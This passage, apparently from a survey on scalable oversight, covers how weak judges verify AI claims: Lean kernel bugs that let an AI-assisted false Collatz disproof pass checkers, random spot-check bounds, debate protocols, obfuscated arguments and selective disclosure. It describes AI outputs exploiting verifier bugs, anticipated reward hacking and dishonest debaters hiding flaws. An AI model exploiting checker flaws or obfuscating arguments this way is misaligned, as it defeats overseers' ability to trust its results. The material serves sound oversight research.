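Hickey's agents also wrote *certificates*, which restate a theorem in simpler terms. The kernel checks that the theorem implies the certificate. For a sorting program, the theorem might cover every possible list in unfamiliar notation, while a certificate might cover only the fact that the program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A certificate can leave out something important, but everything in it follows from the theorem. A judge who understands only the certificate still knows exactly what that part of the proof establishes.

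Trying small cases is another cheap test. Anyone who evaluated the misleading Goldbach statement at 20 would have seen it accept 3 and 3.

When an AI system supplies a written proof along with a Lean version, the two may make different arguments, even if the judge assumes they match. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and finds that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. A valid Lean proof still establishes the theorem if the formal statement is faithful, but it doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the translating system may have repaired or replaced steps to make the Lean proof pass the checker.

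Bastounis and colleagues also proved that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This rules out a procedure that translates every text faithfully, but it doesn't stop a person from checking one short statement, which is usually all a judge needs.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

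In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no placeholders, and both Lean and Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that the disproof relied on a bug in Lean's kernel.

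Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, gave the developers' account a few days later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). He writes that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. A contradiction implies every statement, so someone could have used the bug to "prove" anything. The developers posted a fix within an hour and released Lean 4.32.2 the same day. De Moura attributes the failure to a missing check in the program, not to a flaw in Lean's logical theory.

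Comparator did not protect against the Collatz bug, which lay in how the kernel handled certain definitions. The exploit worked "even when using comparator", according to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026. Running a proof through the kernel a second time catches anything that skipped the kernel the first time, but not a mistake in the kernel itself. Comparator had been unaffected by another bug, fixed six days earlier, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit that bug, a submission had to run its own code in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents (Lean release note, 22 July 2026).

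A second checker, Nanoda, was supposed to guard against this kind of failure. It did not have the Lean bug, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Because of these bugs, Lean never inspected the faulty part of the Collatz file, and Nanoda wrongly accepted it. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug by the time of Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have caught the false proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the Nanoda bug.

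Two checkers may fail together even if they have different bugs, as long as one proof can exploit both. Suppose each of two independently written checkers has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable bug at a given moment. The chance that both contain one is then 1%. That is much safer than relying on one checker, but the calculation assumes that the programs are independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had copied the relevant part of its design from the official kernel and had the same bug.

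More bugs followed in August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three further ways to prove a contradiction, which he had found with the company's internal models. The results for Nanoda were mixed:

| Area of the bug | Fixed in 2026 | Did Nanoda stop the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain definitions (Collatz) | 28 July | Not the week-old version |
| Reuse of earlier results | 21 August | Yes |
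| Classification of expressions | 21 August | No |
| Memory handling | 21 August | Yes, because it doesn't use Lean's memory system |

According to Lean's release note of 21 August 2026, Nanoda accepted the false proof based on the third bug in the table, but the developers believe that lean4lean did not have that bug. In the September notes, Lean's developers stress that all three of Selsam's routes needed deliberately constructed input and would not arise from ordinary source code. That is more reassuring for mathematicians who check their own work than for a judge who receives proofs from an AI system.

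Like Lean, Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, according to *Machine Logic*, which doesn't rule out another serious one.

### Critics and developers

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have doubted formal verification for almost fifty years. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticise and reuse its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply that argument to OpenAI's 722 papers. They object that formal definitions may not capture the intended question, that the checking software is fallible, and that a proof nobody can read is of little use.

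The first objection is well founded, as the misstated benchmarks and Erdős problems show. DeMillo and Lipton go further, arguing that reviewers would have to spend days examining definitions before they could trust a result. This may be true for some problems, but a conjecture that fits in a few lines of existing library definitions takes much less work to examine, which is one reason Adamczewski and Bloom could review their statements at all.

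The second objection is partly right. A judge does have to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the machine that runs it, and the summer's bugs showed that such trust can fail. But DeMillo and Lipton also say a mathematician must trust the AI model's reasoning, and a kernel check removes that need. They cite OpenAI's withdrawal of faulty papers as further evidence of a fragile process. Xena reports that three papers were retracted because of a sign error and that none had Lean code, so those cases, if anything, support formal checking. DeMillo and Lipton also blame Nanoda's failure on "shared architectural blind spots", a description that fits lean4lean better. De Moura's postmortem traces Nanoda's failure to two unrelated bugs.

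The developers responded to the bugs by adding more kernels and making them easier to use. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced a command that rechecks a project in a sandbox, and an option that also runs four additional kernels. Claude models, supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and a proof that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. A compiler bug could still make con-leche give wrong results, but the same bug is unlikely to affect a version in another programming language, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

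This doesn't end the regress that DeMillo and Lipton describe, because the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and that proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. But a false theorem can now pass all the kernels only if each of them has a flaw, or if something they share does, such as the hardware or the axioms.

DeMillo and Lipton also fear a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false result enters a shared library and thousands of later proofs come to depend on it. Fixing a kernel bug quickly is only a partial answer, because the fix doesn't remove false theorems that people have already accepted. However, the proofs remain on file, so a corrected kernel can recheck them and expose any that relied on the known bug. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads. Rechecking would still miss a proof that relied on a bug nobody had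 found.

DeMillo and Lipton's third objection is that a machine-checked proof conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified, and gives mathematicians no new ideas. This objection concerns understanding, which is a good reason to want a readable proof. But a weak judge deciding whether to accept a claim often needs only that bit, provided it is reliable and refers to the right claim.

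### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, two specialists made a public bet of $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof would get past both Comparator and expert readers within a year. One had about eight years of experience with formal methods, and the other writes and reviews Lean's internal tools. To count, the proof must claim a significant result, at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time discussing it, and the flaw, either a subtly wrong statement or an exploited bug, must take at least 48 hours to find.

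The specialist betting that it will happen expects reward hacking, because companies are training increasingly capable models on formal proofs. The other specialist agrees that there will be more bugs and that AI systems will exploit them, but expects people to notice quickly. For example, when somebody wrote the faulty part of the Collatz file as ordinary Lean source code, Lean reported an error before it reached the kernel. Comparator also reduces each submission to a data file that can't run code, so investigators can safely examine a suspicious proof in many ways.

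They disagree about how long a false proof would survive once experts were looking for the flaw. Experts scrutinize a supposed disproof of a famous conjecture because so many people expect the disproof to be wrong. They would probably not scrutinize a routine proof that some program is safe, when it is one of thousands that an AI system produces in a day.

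## Choosing which claims to check on a limited budget

A kernel checks every step of a formal proof, but most arguments contain more claims than a judge has time to check, so the judge has to pick a few. An AI system that can predict which claims the judge will check can confine its mistakes to the others. Picking at random removes that advantage. Zhang and colleagues used the example of a conference schedule to work out how much assurance random checks can give.

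An AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser turns this claim into a list of requirements, such as that Lee's keynote and panel don't overlap. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. If the keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:15, the check fails and the organiser rejects the schedule.

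Suppose the list has ten requirements and the schedule violates one of them. A random draw misses the violation nine times out of ten, so the false claim passes each check with probability q = 0.9. After n checks:

Pr(a false claim passes all n checks) ≤ qⁿ

Since 0.9²⁸ is 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%, the organiser needs 29 passed checks to keep the false acceptance rate below 5%.

This formula works even if the rounds aren't independent, as long as q holds in every round, whatever happened before. Because the AI system may learn from earlier rounds and adapt its answers, the organiser writes the list before the conversation starts, makes a fresh draw each time and uses records that the AI system can't change. If the system revises the schedule, the review starts again, because passes for the old version aren't evidence about the new one.

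The organiser can also keep a running score and stop checking early. The score starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q. A false claim has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a score of 20, so the organiser can accept a claim as soon as it reaches 20, even if some checks were weaker than others. The score isn't the probability that the schedule is correct.

Drawing 29 times at random from a list of ten requirements repeats many checks, while checking each requirement once takes only ten checks and finds every violation. Even without repeats, getting at most a 5% chance of missing a single violation requires checking at least 95% of the list, however long it is. Random sampling saves a lot of work only when a false claim must violate many requirements. If a false claim always violates at least a fifth of them, 14 random draws are enough to meet the 5% limit, whether the list has ten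 requirements or ten thousand.

Zhang and colleagues let an organiser follow up on anything odd, provided that a fixed share of the rounds stays random and the AI system can't tell which rounds those are. But only the random rounds count towards the bound. If one round in five is random, the ten-requirement schedule needs 149 passes. In the paper's own example, with 100 requirements and a person who carries out 90% of the checks correctly, the number is 1,663 if one round in five is random and 332 if every round is.

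Without a random share, questioning has no such guarantee, and its results vary. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers and decided whether to accept them. On one set of science questions, Haiku accepted 14.9% of the wrong initial answers and 66.9% of the right ones without a change. On a harder set, it accepted 32.1% of the wrong ones and 25.0% of the right ones. One explanation the researchers suggest is that Haiku challenged only the claims it partly understood.

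### Mistakes by the checker

People make mistakes even when they compare two times on a timetable. If the organiser gets 2% of the checks wrong, and each mistake on a correct entry looks like a violation, a schedule without conflicts passes all 29 checks only about 56% of the time (0.98²⁹). Mistakes can also make the organiser miss a real violation. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues replace q with 1 − c(1 − q), where c is the chance of carrying out a check correctly. This raises the number of checks from 29 to 30.

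Adding checks lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate, and sometimes no number of checks keeps both acceptably low. If each check has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct schedule, an organiser who wants to accept at least 90% of correct schedules can run at most five checks. Five checks keep false acceptance below 5% only if each has at least a 46% chance of exposing a false claim.

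Zhang and colleagues' protocol rejects a claim at the first failed check. A judge could instead repeat a failed check and reject only if it fails again. If the mistakes are independent, a correct entry fails twice only 0.04% of the time. The table shows how much this helps with a 2% error rate and a 5% limit on false acceptance:

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Checks, rejecting at the first failure | True claims accepted | Checks, repeating failures | True claims accepted |
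|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 90% | 5 | 99.8% |
| 25% | 11 | 80% | 11 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 30 | 55% | 30 | 98.8% |
| 1% | 305 | 0.2% | 311 | 88% |

In practice the mistakes may not be independent, because a confusing record that misled the judge once will probably do so again. It is safer to have a different person or tool repeat the check.

### When small checks beat one large one

A judge could also check the whole claim at once. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches on a task where an AI system supplies the product of two 20-by-20 matrices (grids of numbers), A and B. The judge can redo the whole multiplication or use a shortcut that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. To use the shortcut, the judge picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and also multiplies it by the claimed product. The two results always agree if the claimed product is right,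 and differ at least half the time if it is wrong, whatever the AI system does.

The researchers set limits of 5% for false acceptance and 10% for false rejection, and gave both approaches the same total effort:

| Approach | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the whole multiplication once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

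Redoing the multiplication would be a perfect test if people never made mistakes, but here human error alone makes it miss the first limit. The five small checks meet both limits. However, the researchers assumed the human error rates rather than measuring them. When they halved the assumed mental load of the large check, it also met both limits, at 3.4% and 96.6%.

Small checks are better when each is much easier to carry out correctly and still has a good chance of exposing a false claim. Freivalds' method meets both conditions. Checking one requirement drawn at random from a list of 100 is easy, but if only one requirement is violated, the check finds it just 1% of the time.

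### Letting an opponent choose the step

Random checking is expensive because the judge has to find the error without help. An opponent who has already found it can save the judge that work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge then has to read. They describe the disputed computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one:

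1. Alice, the first debater, writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob, her opponent, names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, Alice's value for it and her values for its two inputs, and checks only that gate.

For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. If the judge instead checked gates at random, keeping the chance of missing a single wrong gate below about 5% would take about three million checks. Using one check also limits the effect of human error, because a judge who is wrong 2% of the time rejects only 2% of true claims.

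The judge doesn't have to trust Bob's accusation, because a correct gate will pass the check, but it does rely on Bob to find a faulty gate if there is one. To guarantee that he does, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, they prove that the judge can settle every problem this kind of debate can handle efficiently, and that the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

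Real debaters have limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocols are called *doubly-efficient* because both the honest debater and the judge work efficiently.

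Some tasks include steps that call for human judgement. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice carries out the task and writes down every step. Bob then names one step he disputes and the earlier steps it depends on. A person judges only the disputed step, so the number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is.

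People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so the paper also describes a version that uses probabilities. Alice might state that three quarters of human raters would call the study flawed. If Bob disputes this, a sample of raters decides whether her figure is close enough.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The debaters can write out an argument that a person could, with enough time, check from beginning to end.
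- Both debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step.
- In the version with probabilities, small errors in those probabilities have only a limited effect on the final answer. An average over many survey responses satisfies this. Whether the number of "yes" responses is odd does not, because one changed response reverses the answer.

Under the third assumption, the probability of the final answer can change by at most K times the largest error in any single judgement, and the number of human judgements needed grows with K². The constants are so large that even with K = 1, the published protocol would need about 20 million sampled judgements to settle one dispute. The researchers' Lean formalisation uses different constants. The theorem shows how the number of judgements grows, but not how many a real debate would need.

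The researchers leave open what happens if human judges are consistently wrong about some steps. A dishonest debater who knew of such steps could build an argument around them.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater can point to a flaw only if they can find it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. The researchers had hoped that debaters could justify a very large argument by expanding only the disputed parts. But dishonest debaters could often build *obfuscated arguments*, which both sides knew were wrong although neither could say where the error was.

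Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it has none can pick a number X and make two claims, that there is no factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor, and no efficient method for doing so is known. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because nearly every small range contains no factor.

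The dishonest debater couldn't do this in doubly-efficient debate, because it requires the full argument in writing, and a complete list of possible factors would have more than 10³⁰⁰ entries. But the same rule excludes true conclusions whose full justification is too long to write out.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA-2048 argument would fool a judge, because it looks too different from an honest one. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this many times. The debater then either has a true claim to defend or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any answer, without knowing which ones are false.

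Random spot checks rarely catch a single flaw in a long argument. If one of 1,000 steps is flawed, 20 random checks will all pass 98% of the time, so passing them barely distinguishes the argument from a sound one. A judge also can't rely on an opponent who says only that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument.

Honest arguments can be just as hard to judge. One honest argument about physics had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. On the final claims, the two sides' largest disagreement was about 100% versus 96% confidence. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable.

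They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose it when it is wrong. The argument must be either small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues responded in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) by giving the opponent an easier task. Alice, the *prover*, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, now only gives a probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge directly. Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses them when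 she is wrong.

Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, and she doesn't know which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever she picks is probably true, so his estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If she uses the same kind of argument within that subclaim, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

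An honest Alice can still beat a dishonest Bob. If Bob gives a true claim a low probability, he must either keep giving low probabilities to true subclaims until the human judgement at the end shows he was wrong, or contradict his earlier estimate, which Alice can point out. The points at stake grow each round, so what Alice gains then outweighs anything she lost earlier.

This works only if Alice's argument is *stable*, which means that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. More precisely, an argument is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε:

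if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε

For example, Alice claims that most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof in which all 100 steps have to be correct has a ρ of 100, because an error in any step breaks it.

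If Alice is right but can't find a stable argument, she loses, so the protocol can reject true claims. An honest Bob can still defeat false ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post explaining the protocol, that stable arguments exist when a claim has enough independent evidence. How often debaters can find such evidence is an open question.

Barnes praised the proof in the comments but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. The problem in those examples was to tell long, fragile honest arguments from dishonest ones, and this protocol rejects both. In reply to another reader, Irving added the condition that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, she may be able to hide a flaw from him.

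The theorem guarantees Bob's success only on average over many questions, so he may still lose on a particular one. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᵐ, where m is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, that factor alone is over a billion. The proof also shows only that good estimates exist. Its procedure for constructing them needs the true answers, so in practice Bob would have to learn to estimate in some other way.

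The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who had joined the project, found and fixed the error.

### Sampling from arguments that tolerate errors

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, return to random checking, but first make sure that it has a good chance of working:

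1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws a subclaim at random and the debate continues on it.
4. When the debate reaches a claim simple enough for a person to judge, that judgement decides who wins.

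Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical method, and says that 66 of them do. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 papers support the method, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported paper. Checking eleven brings his chance of accepting a false majority claim below 5%. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the method, one misreported paper could reverse the conclusion. Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out, so he can object that her argument is too sensitive.

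To measure sensitivity in general, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that every set of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest total that meets this condition. That total is ρ, the same quantity as in the definition of stability. If he draws one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a wrong one whenever the conclusion is wrong.

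Bob only has to understand how the subclaims combine. He doesn't need to know which ones are false, so Alice gains nothing from a flaw that he can't find. Unlike the 2025 guarantee, this one holds for every individual question, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does.

The number of runs needed rises quickly when the subclaims have subclaims of their own. With d levels, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that probability is one in 64, and the judge needs 191 runs to bring the chance of missing a false claim to at most 5%. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of a three-level argument that splits each claim into 99. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving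 answers.

They assume that Alice can find a breakdown with low sensitivity and answer every subclaim in it. They also assume that the final human judgements are correct, which matters more as the number of runs grows. If people are wrong 2% of the time and one failure is enough to reject a claim, a true claim survives 191 judgements only about 2% of the time.

Mathematical proofs are usually too sensitive to errors for either protocol, because every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen et al. (2025) suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest. Lean's kernel would check those proofs in full, so the judge could use the human checks on claims that can still hold despite a few errors.

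### When a few queries make the judge worse

All this theory assumes that the judge draws the right conclusion from each check. A small 2026 experiment shows how a model judge can fail. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and generated 106 questions about them, each with a right and a wrong answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, which gave 318 transcripts. The debaters could read the description, but the judge could not.

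After reading a transcript, the judge could ask a third copy of the model whether the description supported a particular statement. This fact-checker answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". One judge was the same 70B model as the debaters, and the other was a smaller 8B model. The table shows how often the dishonest side won:

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
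|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% (39 transcripts) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The larger judge was wrong in about 30 debates when it had two queries and in six when it had none. The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two main causes.

In about 60% of these cases with the larger judge, the fact-checker had rejected something the honest debater was basically right about. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the party had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no" instead, which made the honest debater look unreliable.

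In about 80% of its cases, the smaller judge had asked the fact-checker about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then took the confirmation as a sign that the dishonest side was right. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country compared with its rival. Confirming that the country lost access to imported tin wouldn't settle that, because the country could have found a substitute and ended up stronger than its rival.

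Confirming that one statement is true gives a judge little evidence about which debater is honest. Suppose 95% of an honest debater's factual statements are true, and 85% of a dishonest debater's. A judge that starts at 50% and confirms one statement should become only 53% confident that its author is the honest debater. If a reliable fact-checker instead finds the statement false, the judge should become 75% confident that its author is dishonest. But if the fact-checker also rejects 10% of true statements, that figure falls to 62%. A judge that treats either result as decisive will make some mistakes it would not have made without the check.

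The fact-checker was itself a language model and made mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that trusted checks harm judges. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of transcripts, because each question appears in three transcripts and all the questions come from three worlds. The result for 20 queries is especially uncertain, because even with no errors in 39 transcripts, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%. The larger judge also did surprisingly well without queries, so the wrong answers may have been easy to recognise. In the published example, only the right answer gives specific figures.

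The judges in Khan and colleagues' study did better with verified quotations, which were labelled for them automatically. The judge in the 2026 experiment had to choose what to ask, phrase the question and interpret the answer, and could make a mistake at each step.

### Choosing queries

The arithmetic and the experiment suggest some practical rules, although the experiment didn't test them:

1. Before starting, estimate the chance that one check would expose a false claim, and work out how many checks the desired error rate requires. If the budget is too small, ask for an argument that tolerates more errors, or leave the question undecided.
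2. Ask the opponent to name the step that is wrong, and check that step first.
3. For each possible query, write down how a "yes" and a "no" would change the verdict. Skip the query if neither would. A judge who did this for the tin imports would probably have asked something else.
4. Ask about one fact at a time, without extra qualifications such as "without dispute", and don't treat "not addressed" as "no".
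5. Put comparable questions to both sides. If the judge checks only one debater's statements, each confirmation makes that debater look better, even when the opponent's statements would have passed too.
6. If a check fails, repeat it with a different person or tool before rejecting the whole argument.
7. Choose some of the checks at random, and don't reveal which ones, so that neither side knows where it can safely make a false claim.

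## How true evidence can still mislead the judge

Rules for choosing queries help only a judge who decides what to look at. In most arguments an advocate decides what the judge sees, and can mislead the judge by presenting evidence that passes every check and leaving out other evidence. Economists call this *selective disclosure* and have studied it since about 1980, using examples such as sellers, job applicants and lawyers.

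### Three passages out of ten

Suppose a text contains ten passages that bear on a question. If the proposed answer is true, seven support it and three count against it. If the answer is false, the numbers are reversed. An advocate quotes three supporting passages, and a string match confirms that all three appear in the text.

A judge who treats the three as a random draw would compare two probabilities:

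Pr(all three support | answer true) = 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 = 35/120

Pr(all three support | answer false) = 3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8 = 1/120

The odds are 35 to 1, so a judge who started at 50% would become 97% confident in the answer. But an advocate who picks the passages can show three that support the answer whether it is true or false. A judge who knows this learns nothing from them and stays at 50%.

Even a little suspicion makes a large difference. If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the advocate picked the passages, and that they were otherwise drawn at random, the odds fall from 35:1 to about 3.4:1.

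*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) gives a similar example. Someone who knows the views of all ten voters in an election tells you that three particular voters support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, you would probably take the three as typical, but if the speaker is trying to persuade you that A will win, you would suspect that they went looking for three supporters.

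The judge can tell whether the answer is true by asking its advocate for a fourth supporting passage, because a false answer has only three. An opponent can also expose a false answer by showing four contrary passages, because a true answer has only three.

Asking for four passages works only if the judge knows roughly how many each case would supply, and real judges seldom know this. A judge who hears from two opposing sides needs to know less. If each side shows every passage it can, the judge can side with whoever has more, as long as most of the relevant passages favour the truth.

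### When silence is informative

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. He proved that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer.

Suppose products have between one and five stars, and each seller has a certificate proving the rating. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect three stars on average, so sellers with four or five would gain by showing their certificates. Buyers would then expect silent sellers to have two stars, so those with three would show theirs too. Two-star sellers would then do the same for the same reason, leaving only one-star sellers with nothing to gain by showing their certificates. Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, in work on warranties.

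Unravelling requires the buyer to know that the seller has a certificate. If some sellers had none, a silent seller might have a good product and no way to prove it. Milgrom points out that the model in effect lets buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but a judge can't verify that without seeing the story.

Uncertainty about what a persuader could have shown can also hurt the persuader. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a persuader who runs one experiment in public, and can then run more in private and reveal only some of the results. The audience doesn't know how many more the persuader can run. If the audience is uncertain enough and the persuader would benefit from choosing which results to reveal, the persuader does worse than one who could commit in advance to what to disclose.

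Limits on length also weaken unravelling. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that nothing withheld is better than the weakest fact shown. This assumption still helps when evidence varies in strength. If a seller may show three customer reviews and the weakest gives two stars, the rest are probably no better. In the ten-passage example, every supporting passage is equally strong, so the judge learns nothing from the assumption. In the model in *Selected Facts*, however, a sender who may reveal only one fact sometimes holds back the strongest, so the receiver has to consider that the case may be better than it looks.

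An advocate's silence is informative when the judge knows that the advocate could have spoken and would have gained by it. It is a bad sign, for example, if an advocate can't produce another supporting passage when asked. But the judge learns nothing when an advocate mentions no contrary passages, because the advocate would leave them out even if they existed.

An opponent's silence about contrary passages does tell the judge something. Suppose that if a refuting passage exists, the opponent would find and quote it with probability f:

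Pr(opponent quotes nothing | refuting passage exists) = 1 − f

Pr(opponent quotes nothing | no such passage) = 1

If the judge initially sees a 50% chance that such a passage exists, and f is 80%, the opponent's silence reduces that chance to 17%. If f is 30%, the chance falls only to 41%. Honest debaters often miss good passages, as the errors in Khan and colleagues' debates showed, so a judge shouldn't assume that f is close to 100%.

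*AI safety via debate* (2018), in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, describes a game where a debater's silence counts as evidence. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is. The judge can't see the photograph, but each debater may reveal only one pixel to the judge. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, he in effect concedes the point, so Alice can establish many facts without using her own pixel. The researchers played the game informally and found it extremely hard to lie successfully against someone who knew how to play.

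Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between persuaders brings out all the relevant facts. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition, because unravelling can work with one party. If the decision-maker lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition isn't enough in general. It can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, and debate tries to create such opposition.

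### How much evidence to demand

In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein worked out the best rules for a judge who can't hear all the evidence. Each of five equally important facts favours one of two sides, so there are 32 possible combinations. The judge wants to side with whoever has at least three facts in their favour. The debaters know all five and can't lie about them, but the judge will hear only two.

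| Rule | Wrong verdicts in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One advocate wins by showing any two favourable facts | 10 |
| One advocate wins by showing two facts from the same group, either 1, 2 and 3 or 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both sides show one fact at the same time (best rule) | 5 on average |
| One side shows a fact and the other replies with one (best rule) | 3 |

Under the first rule, an advocate with exactly two favourable facts always wins, even though three facts favour the other side. The grouping rule is stricter, but an advocate who deserves to win still can, because anyone with three favourable facts must have two in the same group. An advocate with only two often has one in each group and loses. The judge therefore makes fewer mistakes by rejecting some true evidence, even when it is as strong as usual.

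Under the best rule that allows a reply, whether a reply wins depends on the fact it answers. If the first side shows fact 1, the other side wins only by replying with fact 2. If it can't, fact 2 must also favour the first side, so the judge learns about two facts by hearing one. If the first side shows fact 2 instead, the other side must reply with fact 3 or fact 5 to win. If it can show neither, the judge learns that facts 2, 3 and 5 all favour the first side.

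People seem to have a similar intuition about replies. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to consider a debate about education in capital cities in general, where one side had presented evidence that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students could reply with an improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half thought Manila was the best reply, although all four should count equally.

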